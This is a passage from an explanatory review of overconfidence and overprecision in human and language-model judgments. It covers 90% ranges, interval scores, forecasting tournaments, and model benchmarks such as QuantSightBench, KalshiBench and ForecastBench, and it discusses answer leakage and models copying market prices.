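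The harm was greatest when the models were relatively unsure. When a model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing its answer did not improve participants' accuracy and raised their overconfidence by 13 to 16 points. A stated confidence of 90% sounds reassuring, and participants had no way of knowing that fewer than 60% of GPT-4o's answers at that confidence were right.

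## Overprecision in ninety per cent ranges

To study judgements about quantities, such as the population of the United Kingdom, psychologists ask people for a low and a high number and tell them to be 90% sure that the truth lies between the two. A single miss could be bad luck, so the experimenter asks each person for many ranges. If only eleven of a person's twenty ranges contain the truth, her coverage is 55% rather than 90%, and her ranges are too narrow.

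Ninety per cent ranges measure overprecision separately from overestimation, because someone guessing the population of a country isn't judging their own performance. Confidence in a single answer mixes the two. If the true value falls outside someone's ranges more than ten per cent of the time, and equally often above and below, they show only overprecision.

### How often people's ranges contain the truth

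Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa collected some of the earliest evidence of overprecision from Harvard students in the late 1960s and published it in 1982. Their participants' 98% ranges missed the truth around 40% of the time, instead of 2%. Participants who gave 99.8% ranges did hardly any better. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, quote Alpert and Raiffa's plea to their participants: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" The extreme fractiles are the two ends of the range.

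Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for ranges around quantities such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. They considered whether the ranges were the right width on average but varied at random. Random variation lowers coverage, because a range that is too narrow loses more hits than one that is too wide by the same amount gains. This explained some of the shortfall in coverage, but most of it came from ranges that were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, in an online essay defending narrow ranges, put the usual coverage of people's 90% ranges at 40% to 60%.

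Professional experience doesn't seem to eliminate overprecision. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 40 quarterly surveys of senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies, from 2001 to 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500 stock index over the next year. They also gave an 80% range, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below the low figure and a 1-in-10 chance that it would exceed the high one. Over more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell within the range only 36.3% of the time. It was below the range 30.5% of the time and above it 33.2% of the time, so optimism can't be the main reason for the misses.

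The average range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns spanned 42.2 points, from −13.4% to 28.8%, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that. When markets were turbulent, executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough. In the calmer half of the quarters, 51% of the ranges contained the actual return, compared with 23% in the more volatile half.

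This evidence is weaker than the large number of forecasts makes it look, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and one-year forecasts made three months apart overlap. The surveys cover only about ten years of market history, including two crashes. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and calculated a standard error of 7.8 points, which still leaves coverage far below 80%. To check for weak arithmetic, they also asked the executives a question about compound growth, and found that errors on it were not significantly related to the width of the ranges.

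*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 14,800 forecasts, found that the executives' predictions were unbiased but their ranges were still far too narrow. According to the paper's estimate, quoted in the trade magazine Benefits Canada, executives whose range had missed the outcome widened the next one by about 7.5 points on average, but would have needed another 23.1 points to be well calibrated.

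### Ranges that ignore the confidence level

A 99% range should be much wider than a 75% range, and more than twice as wide if the quantity has a bell-shaped distribution. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments in which people gave ranges of about the same width whatever level of confidence the experimenter requested. The same ranges therefore look very overconfident as 90% ranges and less so as 50% ranges.

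Teigen and Jørgensen also asked people how confident they were in the ranges they had given. Their confidence in 90% ranges could be 50% or less, though the share of ranges that contained the true value was lower still. Suppose 40% of a person's 90% ranges contain the true value and she expects 50% to. She is overconfident by 50 percentage points relative to the 90% she was asked for, but by 10 points relative to her own expectation.

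The same thing happens when people estimate for a living. Jørgensen, in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, paid 62 software developers their normal fees to estimate the hours needed to build a program that recommends running shoes. He asked half for a 98% range and half for an 80% range. The median width was 44% of the most likely effort in the 98% group and 40% in the 80% group. Judging by records of real projects, the 98% ranges should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% ranges. Nobody built the program, so the experiment can't show how often the ranges would have contained the actual effort. Jørgensen concludes that the developers ignored the confidence level because they had no method for telling 98% from 80%, and that this explains narrow ranges better than overconfidence does.

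### Scoring a range

Coverage is not enough to judge a set of ranges. Someone could reach exactly 90% by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to miss. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also charges for width. For a range from $l$ to $u$, a true value $y$ and a requested confidence of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the range})$$

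where the distance is zero if the range contains $y$. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses costs 20 times as much as a unit of width.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a forecasting test for language models, include a question about the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025. The answer was 117.6 million ounces. Three invented 90% ranges would score as follows:

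| Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Interval score | Score using natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | 10 | 20 × 7.6 = 152 | 162 | 1.43 |
| 90 to 150 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 500 | 490 | 0 | 490 | 3.91 |

Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms first, so questions with answers in the billions don't outweigh the rest. For the narrow range, the width is then $\ln(110/100)=0.095$ and the distance is $\ln(117.6/110)=0.067$, which gives $0.095+20\times0.067$, or about 1.43.

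The factor of 20 makes an honest 90% range score best on average. Raising the top of the range by one unit always loses one point, but avoids losing 20 if the true value is higher still. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

### Small models and Fermi questions

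*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate of something nobody is likely to have looked up, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The test, FermiEval, uses 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and another 500 for tuning methods. A model answers with a range in whole powers of ten, for example from $10^{12}$ to $10^{14}$. The main models were small and cheap, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

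On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. As with Teigen and Jørgensen's participants, the requested confidence made little difference. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. Because whole powers of ten are coarse units, a model might reasonably give the same range for 95% and 99%, but that range should then be wide enough for 99%. Epstein and colleagues brought coverage close to its target with conformal adjustment, which widens the ranges after the model has given them, by an amount calculated from questions with known answers.

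Errors in the answer key may explain some of the shortfall. The key gives $10^{13}$ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but the state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the correct number is more than $3\times10^{14}$. Such errors reduce coverage at every level of confidence, but about a third of the key's answers would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole gap between 65% and 99%.

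### Larger models and forecasts

QuantSightBench tests 11 larger and newer models, all with training data that ended before September 2025. Its 1,000 questions come from news articles, and Qin and Andriushchenko chose ones with answers due between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving its 90% range.

None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer.

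Even these figures may make the models look better than they are, because some of the questions hardly require a forecast. One is how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, which they had settled in November 2024. Another is how many deaths were confirmed in an air crash that happened in June 2025. A model that finds the answer can give a very narrow range that contains it. Coverage was about 86% when models searched once and 65% when they searched five times, presumably because they searched more when the answer was harder to find.

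Coverage also fell as the true answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half of those. Part of this decline may come from sorting questions by their true answers, much like the sorting problem behind the hard-easy effect. A surprisingly large answer is more likely both to land in the top group and to fall above the model's range. But each group spans about a factor of ten, and most surprises are smaller than that, so sorting probably explains only a little of the decline.

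Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. Unlike the small models in FermiEval, these models gave wider ranges when asked for higher confidence, but they widened them too little, so coverage fell further below the target as the target rose. In a separate comparison, specifying 90% in the prompt, rather than giving no confidence level, raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68.2% to 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67.0% to 73.6%. This closed only about a third of the gap between each model's usual coverage and 90%.

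Developers let users set how much some models reason before they answer. With a short background text instead of a search tool, more reasoning had these effects on the coverage of 90% ranges:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

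With 1,000 questions, differences of a point or two could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5's gain of about 7 points is too large to be chance, but it may not carry over to other questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, which also included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. Their 400 questions asked for statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. More reasoning made the ranges somewhat wider, but coverage didn't improve significantly.

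Coverage in that test was also far lower, between 9% and 44% for 95% ranges. Claude Opus 4.5 covered about 43% of the answers, compared with 65% to 73% for its 90% ranges in QuantSightBench. One reason may be the wording, since at least some of the prompts asked for a "95% confidence interval". In statistics, that term usually refers to the sampling error of a survey, which may be only a percentage point or two in a large survey. A model that interpreted the question this way would give a narrow range even if it had little information about the true figure. Many ranges were also in the wrong place. On questions about Americans' health, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median of the true values was 40.3%.

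No people answered the questions in these three tests, so the results can't show whether people or models are more overprecise. Most of the models in QuantSightBench gave 90% ranges that contained the true answer more often than people's usually do, but the models had a search tool and, in some cases, could look up the answer.

### Why ranges come out too narrow

One explanation is that people think of too few possibilities. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson (2007), in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, proposed that a person recalls a small sample of similar cases and treats it as if it showed the full spread of possible values. For example, someone who has to guess the population of an unfamiliar country might think of five comparable countries and give a range from the smallest to the largest. If the sixth country comes from the same group, it is equally likely to have any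 rank from first to sixth in size. It is outside her range if it ranks first or last, so her coverage is four out of six, or 67%. With $n$ remembered cases, it is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

and she would need 19 cases to reach 90%. This would also explain why the requested confidence makes so little difference. Once her range includes every case she can think of, she has nothing to tell her how much further to go.

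The theory also explains why people are better at judging a range that somebody else has chosen. If someone who knows five cases counts how many fall within the given range, the share will be too high on some questions and too low on others, but right on average. Language models showed a similar mixture of errors in LifeEval, where the experimenters set the range around a guessed age at death. The models were overconfident when the range extended one year either side of the guess and underconfident when it extended twenty. Those were different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

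Epstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation for models, which they call the perception tunnel. They assume that a model has information about the whole distribution of possible answers, but uses only a slice of it each time it responds and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice contains a share $\beta$ of the total probability, a range meant to have a coverage of $1-\alpha$ will have a coverage of $\beta(1-\alpha)$. With $\beta=0.65$, coverage would be 58.5% for 90% ranges, 61.8% for 95% ranges and 64.4% for 99% ranges. GPT-4o mini's figures of 63%, 59% and 64% roughly match this, but they are also consistent with coverage that is the same at all three levels.

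A better test would use the theory's claim that the slice is in a different place each time. If that claim is right, a model's ranges should shift when someone repeats the question, and combining many of them should produce a range with the right coverage. Epstein and colleagues prove that this follows from their assumption but don't test it on a model. Until someone does, the perception tunnel is mostly another description of the flat coverage it is meant to explain.

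In *Overprecision Is a Property of Thinking Systems* (2023), Don Moore argues more broadly that both people and artificial systems are overprecise because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong. The results on models fit his claim, since every model in all three tests fell short of its target. But the causes could differ. People may neglect possibilities because their memory is limited, while a model might have learned to give narrow ranges from text in which people give them. The claim is also so general that it is hard to say what would count against it. One result that fits it poorly is LifeEval's underconfidence at twenty years, where the models gave a wide range too little probability.

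### Does the need to be informative excuse narrow ranges?

Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued in 1995 that people avoid very wide ranges because such ranges are no use to the listener. Dorst and Mandelkern build on this idea. A guest who says she will arrive at about half past five is more helpful than one who says between five and eight, even though she is more likely to be wrong. Dorst and Mandelkern think people answer a researcher's request for a range the same way, balancing being right against being informative, and pay little attention to the unfamiliar words "90% confident".

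If people narrow their ranges to be more informative, that would explain why the width hardly changes with the requested confidence, and why people doubt their own 90% ranges. In one experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, participants gave ten such ranges and estimated that only six were right. It would also explain why people do better when asked for each end separately. When the question is "what number are you 90% sure is too low?", a lower number is no less informative than a higher one, so people have less reason to narrow the range. In another experiment they cite, 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave the range directly and 57% of the time when they gave each end separately.

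The argument can't explain all of the overprecision. The finance executives also answered a separate question about each end of the range, and their ranges still contained the true value only 36% of the time. One reader objected that people who understood the task and had a reason to be accurate should give wider ranges. The reply was that most studies hadn't rewarded accuracy properly and that doing so might be hard. Paying people to get exactly nine out of ten ranges right would encourage them to give nine infinitely wide ranges and one that was sure to be wrong. The interval score, which dates from 1972, solves that problem. Soll and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of ranges and paid participants according to how accurate those probabilities were, and participants were still overconfident.

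Dorst and Mandelkern add that even if narrow ranges are a mistake in an experiment, they may come from a habit that works well almost everywhere else. A chat assistant could have the same excuse when a user casually asks how many people live in a city, but not when she asks for a 90% range, because she has then specified how often the range should contain the answer. If a shopkeeper orders enough stock to meet the top of a 90% range for demand, she expects to run out about one time in twenty. If the range actually contains demand only 75% of the time and misses equally on both sides, she will run out about one time in eight.

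The prompt in QuantSightBench's main test was even harder to misunderstand. It described the model as a calibrated forecasting assistant and included instructions to give a lower value, a median and an upper value, and to use wide ranges if the model found no relevant articles. A model that gives narrow ranges after those instructions either lacks information about how wide a 90% range should be or fails to use it.

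### Asking for the whole distribution

Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tried a different way of asking in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010). They divided all the possible values into intervals, had people give a probability for each one, and calculated a 90% range from those probabilities. These ranges were better calibrated than the ones people gave directly, probably because the method makes people consider values they would otherwise ignore.

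Soll and colleagues used this method to find out why people are still overprecise. They asked, for instance, how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work, and 594 participants set a slider for each band of times. The answer is uncertain both because commuting times vary from worker to worker and because participants don't know exactly how they vary. Someone who knew the census figures could report them, but everyone else should spread their probabilities more widely to allow for their ignorance.

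Participants' distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, or slightly more so, which was too narrow for people who didn't know the census figures. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 points. Telling some participants the median made their distributions more accurate but no narrower, although participants who weren't told it should have given wider ones.

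In another experiment, with 960 people, Soll and colleagues asked some participants to choose the band they thought was most common and estimate the chance that a random worker was in it. Their average estimate was 41%, but the bands they chose contained only 28% of cases. Other participants estimated the share of workers in the most common band, whichever band that was. Their average estimate was 42%, close to the real 41%. So people had a good idea of how concentrated commuting times and similar quantities are, but didn't allow enough for the chance that they had chosen the wrong band.

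Suppose the most common band contains 41% of workers and the next contains 20%. If someone is 60% sure which is which, the chance that a worker is in the band she chooses is $0.6\times41\%+0.4\times20\%$, or about 33%. She should give a figure below 41% unless she is certain. Participants who felt unsure did give lower figures. But those who felt very sure gave higher figures than people who were estimating the share itself, which makes no sense, because being sure which band is most common doesn't change the share of workers in it. Soll and colleagues conclude that people know they are ignorant but average the two kinds of uncertainty instead of adding them.

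With a language model, researchers can look for a wider distribution without asking for one. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer the Fermi questions with a single whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They then added up the most likely numbers until the total reached the requested confidence. The other main models' developers didn't make enough of these probabilities available. The results for GPT-4o mini were:

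| Requested confidence | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage from token probabilities | Interval score of stated ranges | Interval score from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage rose sharply at every level, so the model's token probabilities contained some uncertainty that its stated ranges left out. But for 90% ranges the interval score got worse, because the extra width added more to the penalty than the avoided misses removed. The token probabilities gave a better range only at 95% and 99%, where misses are penalized more heavily. Coverage for 99% ranges may have reached only 90% because the method ignores any number outside the top 20 tokens. The two methods also differ in that the model could reason briefly before stating a range but had to give the single number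 immediately.

Reading a model's token probabilities also differs from asking people to set sliders, which makes them think about each possible value. Asking a model to state a distribution is closer to the slider task. Hobor and colleagues describe an earlier study that did this, *OpenEstimate* (2026), in which six leading models gave distributions that were often inaccurate and overconfident. Asking in different ways helped only modestly.

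## Experts' and models' probabilities for world events

Many forecasts concern events rather than quantities. The forecaster gives the probability that, for example, a government will fall by the end of the year. A probability of 10% amounts to 90% confidence that it won't fall, so forecasters are overconfident when their probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%, and underconfident, or hedging, when they are too close to 50%.

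### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of world events for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made their living "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends", according to a review quoted in the blog post *the dismal performance* (2010). They included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts, and made 82,361 predictions. Tetlock asked them, for instance, whether apartheid would end peacefully and Quebec would secede from Canada.

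A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock then compared these probabilities with how often the outcomes happened.

About 15% of the events that experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, a figure that also appears in a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*. More than a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen. Rounding may explain a little of this, since an expert who rounded to the nearest 10% would record a 4% chance as 0. But rounding accounts for at most 5 percentage points of error at each end of the scale.

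Tetlock also studied how the experts reasoned. Using terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, he called those who explained events with one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many partial explanations "foxes". Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs. They were also slightly more accurate than someone who gives every outcome an equal chance, while hedgehogs were less accurate than this baseline.

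Overconfident experts can know something about what will happen and still score worse than a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. Suppose an expert puts 100% on one of three outcomes each time and is right half the time, which is better than the one in three expected from guessing. If her score is the sum of the squared errors over the three outcomes, so that lower is better, she scores 0 when she is right and 2 when she is wrong, an average of 1. Giving each outcome one third always scores 0.67. Tetlock didn't assign anyone to a style of reasoning, so his results can't show that becoming more like a fox would improve a hedgehog's forecasts.

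### A forecasting tournament

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the team's data, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

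The researchers measured each forecaster's confidence as the probability they gave to the outcome they considered most likely. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by only 2.1 points. Moore and colleagues put the overconfidence of Tetlock's earlier experts at 12 points.

Forecasters still claimed certainty too often. They gave a probability of 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true. Forecasts at 95% were better calibrated, with 90% coming true. The errors at 100% added roughly 1.2 percentage points to the average overconfidence, more than half of the total.

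The two studies differed in several ways, including who took part, and nobody has tested all the differences separately. The tournament forecasters were well-educated volunteers, more than 60% of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. They weren't chosen for expertise in the topics, and their self-rated expertise had little relation to their accuracy or calibration. They could also skip questions and receive the median score of their group or team, so they had a reason to answer only when they expected to do better than that. The superforecasters, the top 2% of the first year's participants, can't explain the result, because the analysis left them out once the project had moved them into elite teams.

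The tournament also graded forecasts by Brier score and ranked participants on a leaderboard. Tetlock's experts had no such reward for accuracy, and Moore and colleagues point out that people who appear in the media may gain from bold claims. Forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than newcomers, which suggests that regular feedback did not teach them calibration. They may have been careful from the start because they knew they would be scored.

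Forecasters could update their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. Updating made their forecasts more accurate as the closing date approached, but their confidence rose too, so they remained slightly overconfident throughout. Updating also let them correct their worst forecasts, which were the extreme ones made soon after a question opened.

The kind of question probably matters most. The tournament's questions had clear rules for deciding the outcome, and most closed within a year. Tetlock's experts were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields, but about 3 points overconfident about short-term outcomes outside them. The 3-point figure is close to the tournament's, even though these experts had no leaderboard. Experts in a field were also no more accurate than outsiders, so their expertise mainly made them more confident.

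The tournament's questions were not otherwise easier, since IARPA tried to exclude events with a probability below 10% or above 90%. Harder questions usually produce more overconfidence. The project's training and teamwork helped, but the benefits were small in absolute terms because untrained people working alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points.

### Models on prediction-market questions

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The questions in this test, KalshiBench, closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models received each question and its rules but no news, and gave a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes".

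The published calibration scores are unreliable for most of the models, because these models seem to have reported their confidence in their own answers instead of the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number of 50% or more on 299 of the 300 questions. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, since 40% of the outcomes were "yes". But its answers were right 65% of the time. If the numbers were instead its confidence in its answers, Nel would have scored a confident and correct "no" as a confident mistake. This undermines his conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

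Comparing each model's confidence in its own answer with its accuracy largely avoids the problem. All five models were overconfident by that measure: Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points, DeepSeek-V3.2 by 9, Kimi-K2 by 12, GPT-5.2 by 15 and Qwen3-235B by 16. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole scale, so its numbers are probably real probabilities of "yes", apart from a few that conflict with its answers. Its most extreme forecasts were about as unreliable as those of Tetlock's experts:

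| Forecaster | Forecast | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | Impossible or nearly impossible | 85% |
| Tetlock's experts | Certain | Less than 75% |
| Tournament forecasters | 100% | 84% |
| Tournament forecasters | 95% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0–10% chance (average 5%) | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90–100% chance (average 95%) | 70% |

The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 are based on only 36 and 20 forecasts. Even so, if the questions were unrelated, chance would rarely produce errors this large. The tournament forecasters could read the news and revise their forecasts, while the model had to predict events that happened about half a year after its training data ended. This disadvantage explains the model's lower accuracy but doesn't justify its confidence, because a forecaster without recent news should give less extreme probabilities.

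### Newer models and hedging

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested newer models on 287 yes-or-no questions. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026, using only material published before that date. With search tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-6 Astra's expected calibration error was 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110.

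A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still show some error on this test. If forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has about 29 questions, and luck alone moves the share of events that happen in each bin by an average of about 6 points. GPT-6 Astra's error is therefore about what perfect calibration would produce. Claude Opus 5.5's error is probably too large to be explained by luck alone, but the measure doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or hedged.

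Search lowered the calibration error of seven of the eight models. Without search, models gave a 60% to 83% probability that South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate unchanged in July, apparently because it had done so many times before. With search, they found signs of a coming increase and lowered the probability to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate. News could also mislead the models. All of them gave a film a 72% to 99% chance of earning more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, in line with industry forecasts, but it earned $43.1 million.

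Hedging was a concern with earlier systems. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news before forecasting. It approached the accuracy of human crowds but was underconfident in some of its forecasts. Two tests on football matches in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether newer models still hedge.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that all four systems it tested were underconfident about the outcomes they considered most likely. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude, but with only 104 matches, luck alone could produce an error of about 0.08. The systems also mostly picked the same winners, so their agreement adds little evidence. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, so even a forecaster with sensible probabilities could have looked underconfident. Betting $100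 on the bookmaker's favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. But its calibration curves used the average forecast of seven model versions, which can hide overconfidence in individual models because averaging tends to make forecasts less extreme. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, find independent evidence and both arrive at 80%. Each has evidence that multiplies the odds by four, so their combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of their forecasts is still 80%. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by pushing its averaged forecasts towards 0% or 100%. In a 2015 class published by Edge, Tetlock listed that step among the four main reasons for the project's success.

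Models from late 2025 were overconfident about Kalshi's questions, and the clearest underconfidence in 2026 came from a competition in which favourites did better than expected. These results don't support a general claim that models hedge. As with quiz questions, whether forecasts are overconfident or underconfident can depend on the questions as well as the forecaster.

### Models against human groups

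Most comparisons between people and models concern overall accuracy, which combines calibration with discrimination. ForecastBench, introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, uses only questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some come from prediction markets and others from databases of economic figures or armed conflicts. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists these Brier scores from the 2024 results:

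| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, given the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best model, without the crowd's forecast | 0.136 |

Superforecasters were still ahead of every model in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison relies on forecasts superforecasters made in 2024, while the models keep improving and answer new questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable, because the institute has to estimate statistically how the 2024 group would have done on questions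 it never saw.

Comparing scores from different tests can't settle the matter either. GPT-6 Astra's result in the test by Wang and colleagues is equivalent to a Brier score of 0.173, much worse than the superforecasters' 0.096. But many of Wang and colleagues' questions asked whether a figure would be above or below its most recent value, which is often close to a coin toss.

Models competed on the same questions as people in tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and that other AI systems came second and fifth.

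A ranking doesn't show whether the winner was well calibrated. The top score among hundreds of entrants partly reflects luck, and an entrant who cares only about coming first may do better by giving more extreme probabilities than they believe. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares cup results to exhibition matches and says that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

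### Leaked answers and copied prices

Testing a model on past events is quick, but its training data may include the outcomes, or a search may return an article written or updated afterwards. These leaks distort measured calibration as well as accuracy. Suppose a model gives each of 40 events a 95% chance, and the outcomes of 20 of them were leaked, all of which happened. If 14 of the other 20 happened, then 34 of the 40 happened, or 85%, and the model appears 10 points overconfident. But only 70% of the events without leaks happened, so on those it was 25 points overconfident.

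Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) claimed in *AIA Forecaster* that their system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, but they tested it on questions whose outcomes were already known. They took precautions against leaks of those outcomes. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that researchers admit to leaks in many studies of this kind, and it doesn't accept such studies as proof that any system matches superforecasters.

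Wang and colleagues also used past events, but took precautions to keep the models from knowing the outcomes. Without search, the models did little better than giving every event a 50% chance, so they probably hadn't seen the outcomes in training. For searches, the researchers combined an archive of pages saved before the forecast date with live web pages, and had another model remove pages that contained later information. A stricter check of 3,087 pages found 14 that that model should have removed. Searching only the archive, which can't contain later news, produced about four fifths of the improvement from search.

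A language model can be well calibrated on world events by copying prediction market prices. On these markets, the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is roughly the traders' probability for it. If events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time, a model that repeats the price will be well calibrated even if it has no other information about the events or about its own limits. It would have no price to copy if a user asked whether her own project would finish on time.

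In the 2024 ForecastBench results, the best model's Brier score improved from 0.136 to 0.122 when it had the crowd's forecast. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. On market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median forecast came close to the price but did not beat it.

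A forecaster can add information without being more accurate than the market price, if combining the forecast with the price is more accurate than using the price alone. A preprint by the company Vaticinus, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), tested for this over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that models added almost nothing, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The superforecaster result comes from a single round, so it needs confirmation.

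To hide the market price from the models, Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market websites, and they compared the models with that price on 54 questions. Every model did worse than the market without search, but six of the eight came close to it or did slightly better with search. Those six must have got most of their information from somewhere other than the blocked sites, though they could still have found the odds quoted in news articles. The market was also not always a demanding standard, because half of the 33 questions taken directly from it had attracted less than about $10,400 in bets.

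Developers can also correct a model's probabilities after it has given them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, combines several attempts at each question and applies a version of Platt scaling. In its basic form, this method turns a probability $p$ into a new one $p'$ with

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from earlier forecasts with known outcomes. If $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, a forecast of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A value of $b$ above 1 corrects hedging instead. The corrected forecasts can be well calibrated even if the model's own are not, but a user who asks the same model directly in a chat gets the uncorrected number.

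## Estimates of one's own score before and after a task

People forecast their own results as well as world events, which are mostly outside their control. For example, a student may guess her exam score, and a builder may predict how a difficult job will go before deciding whether to take it on.

### Eighteen quizzes

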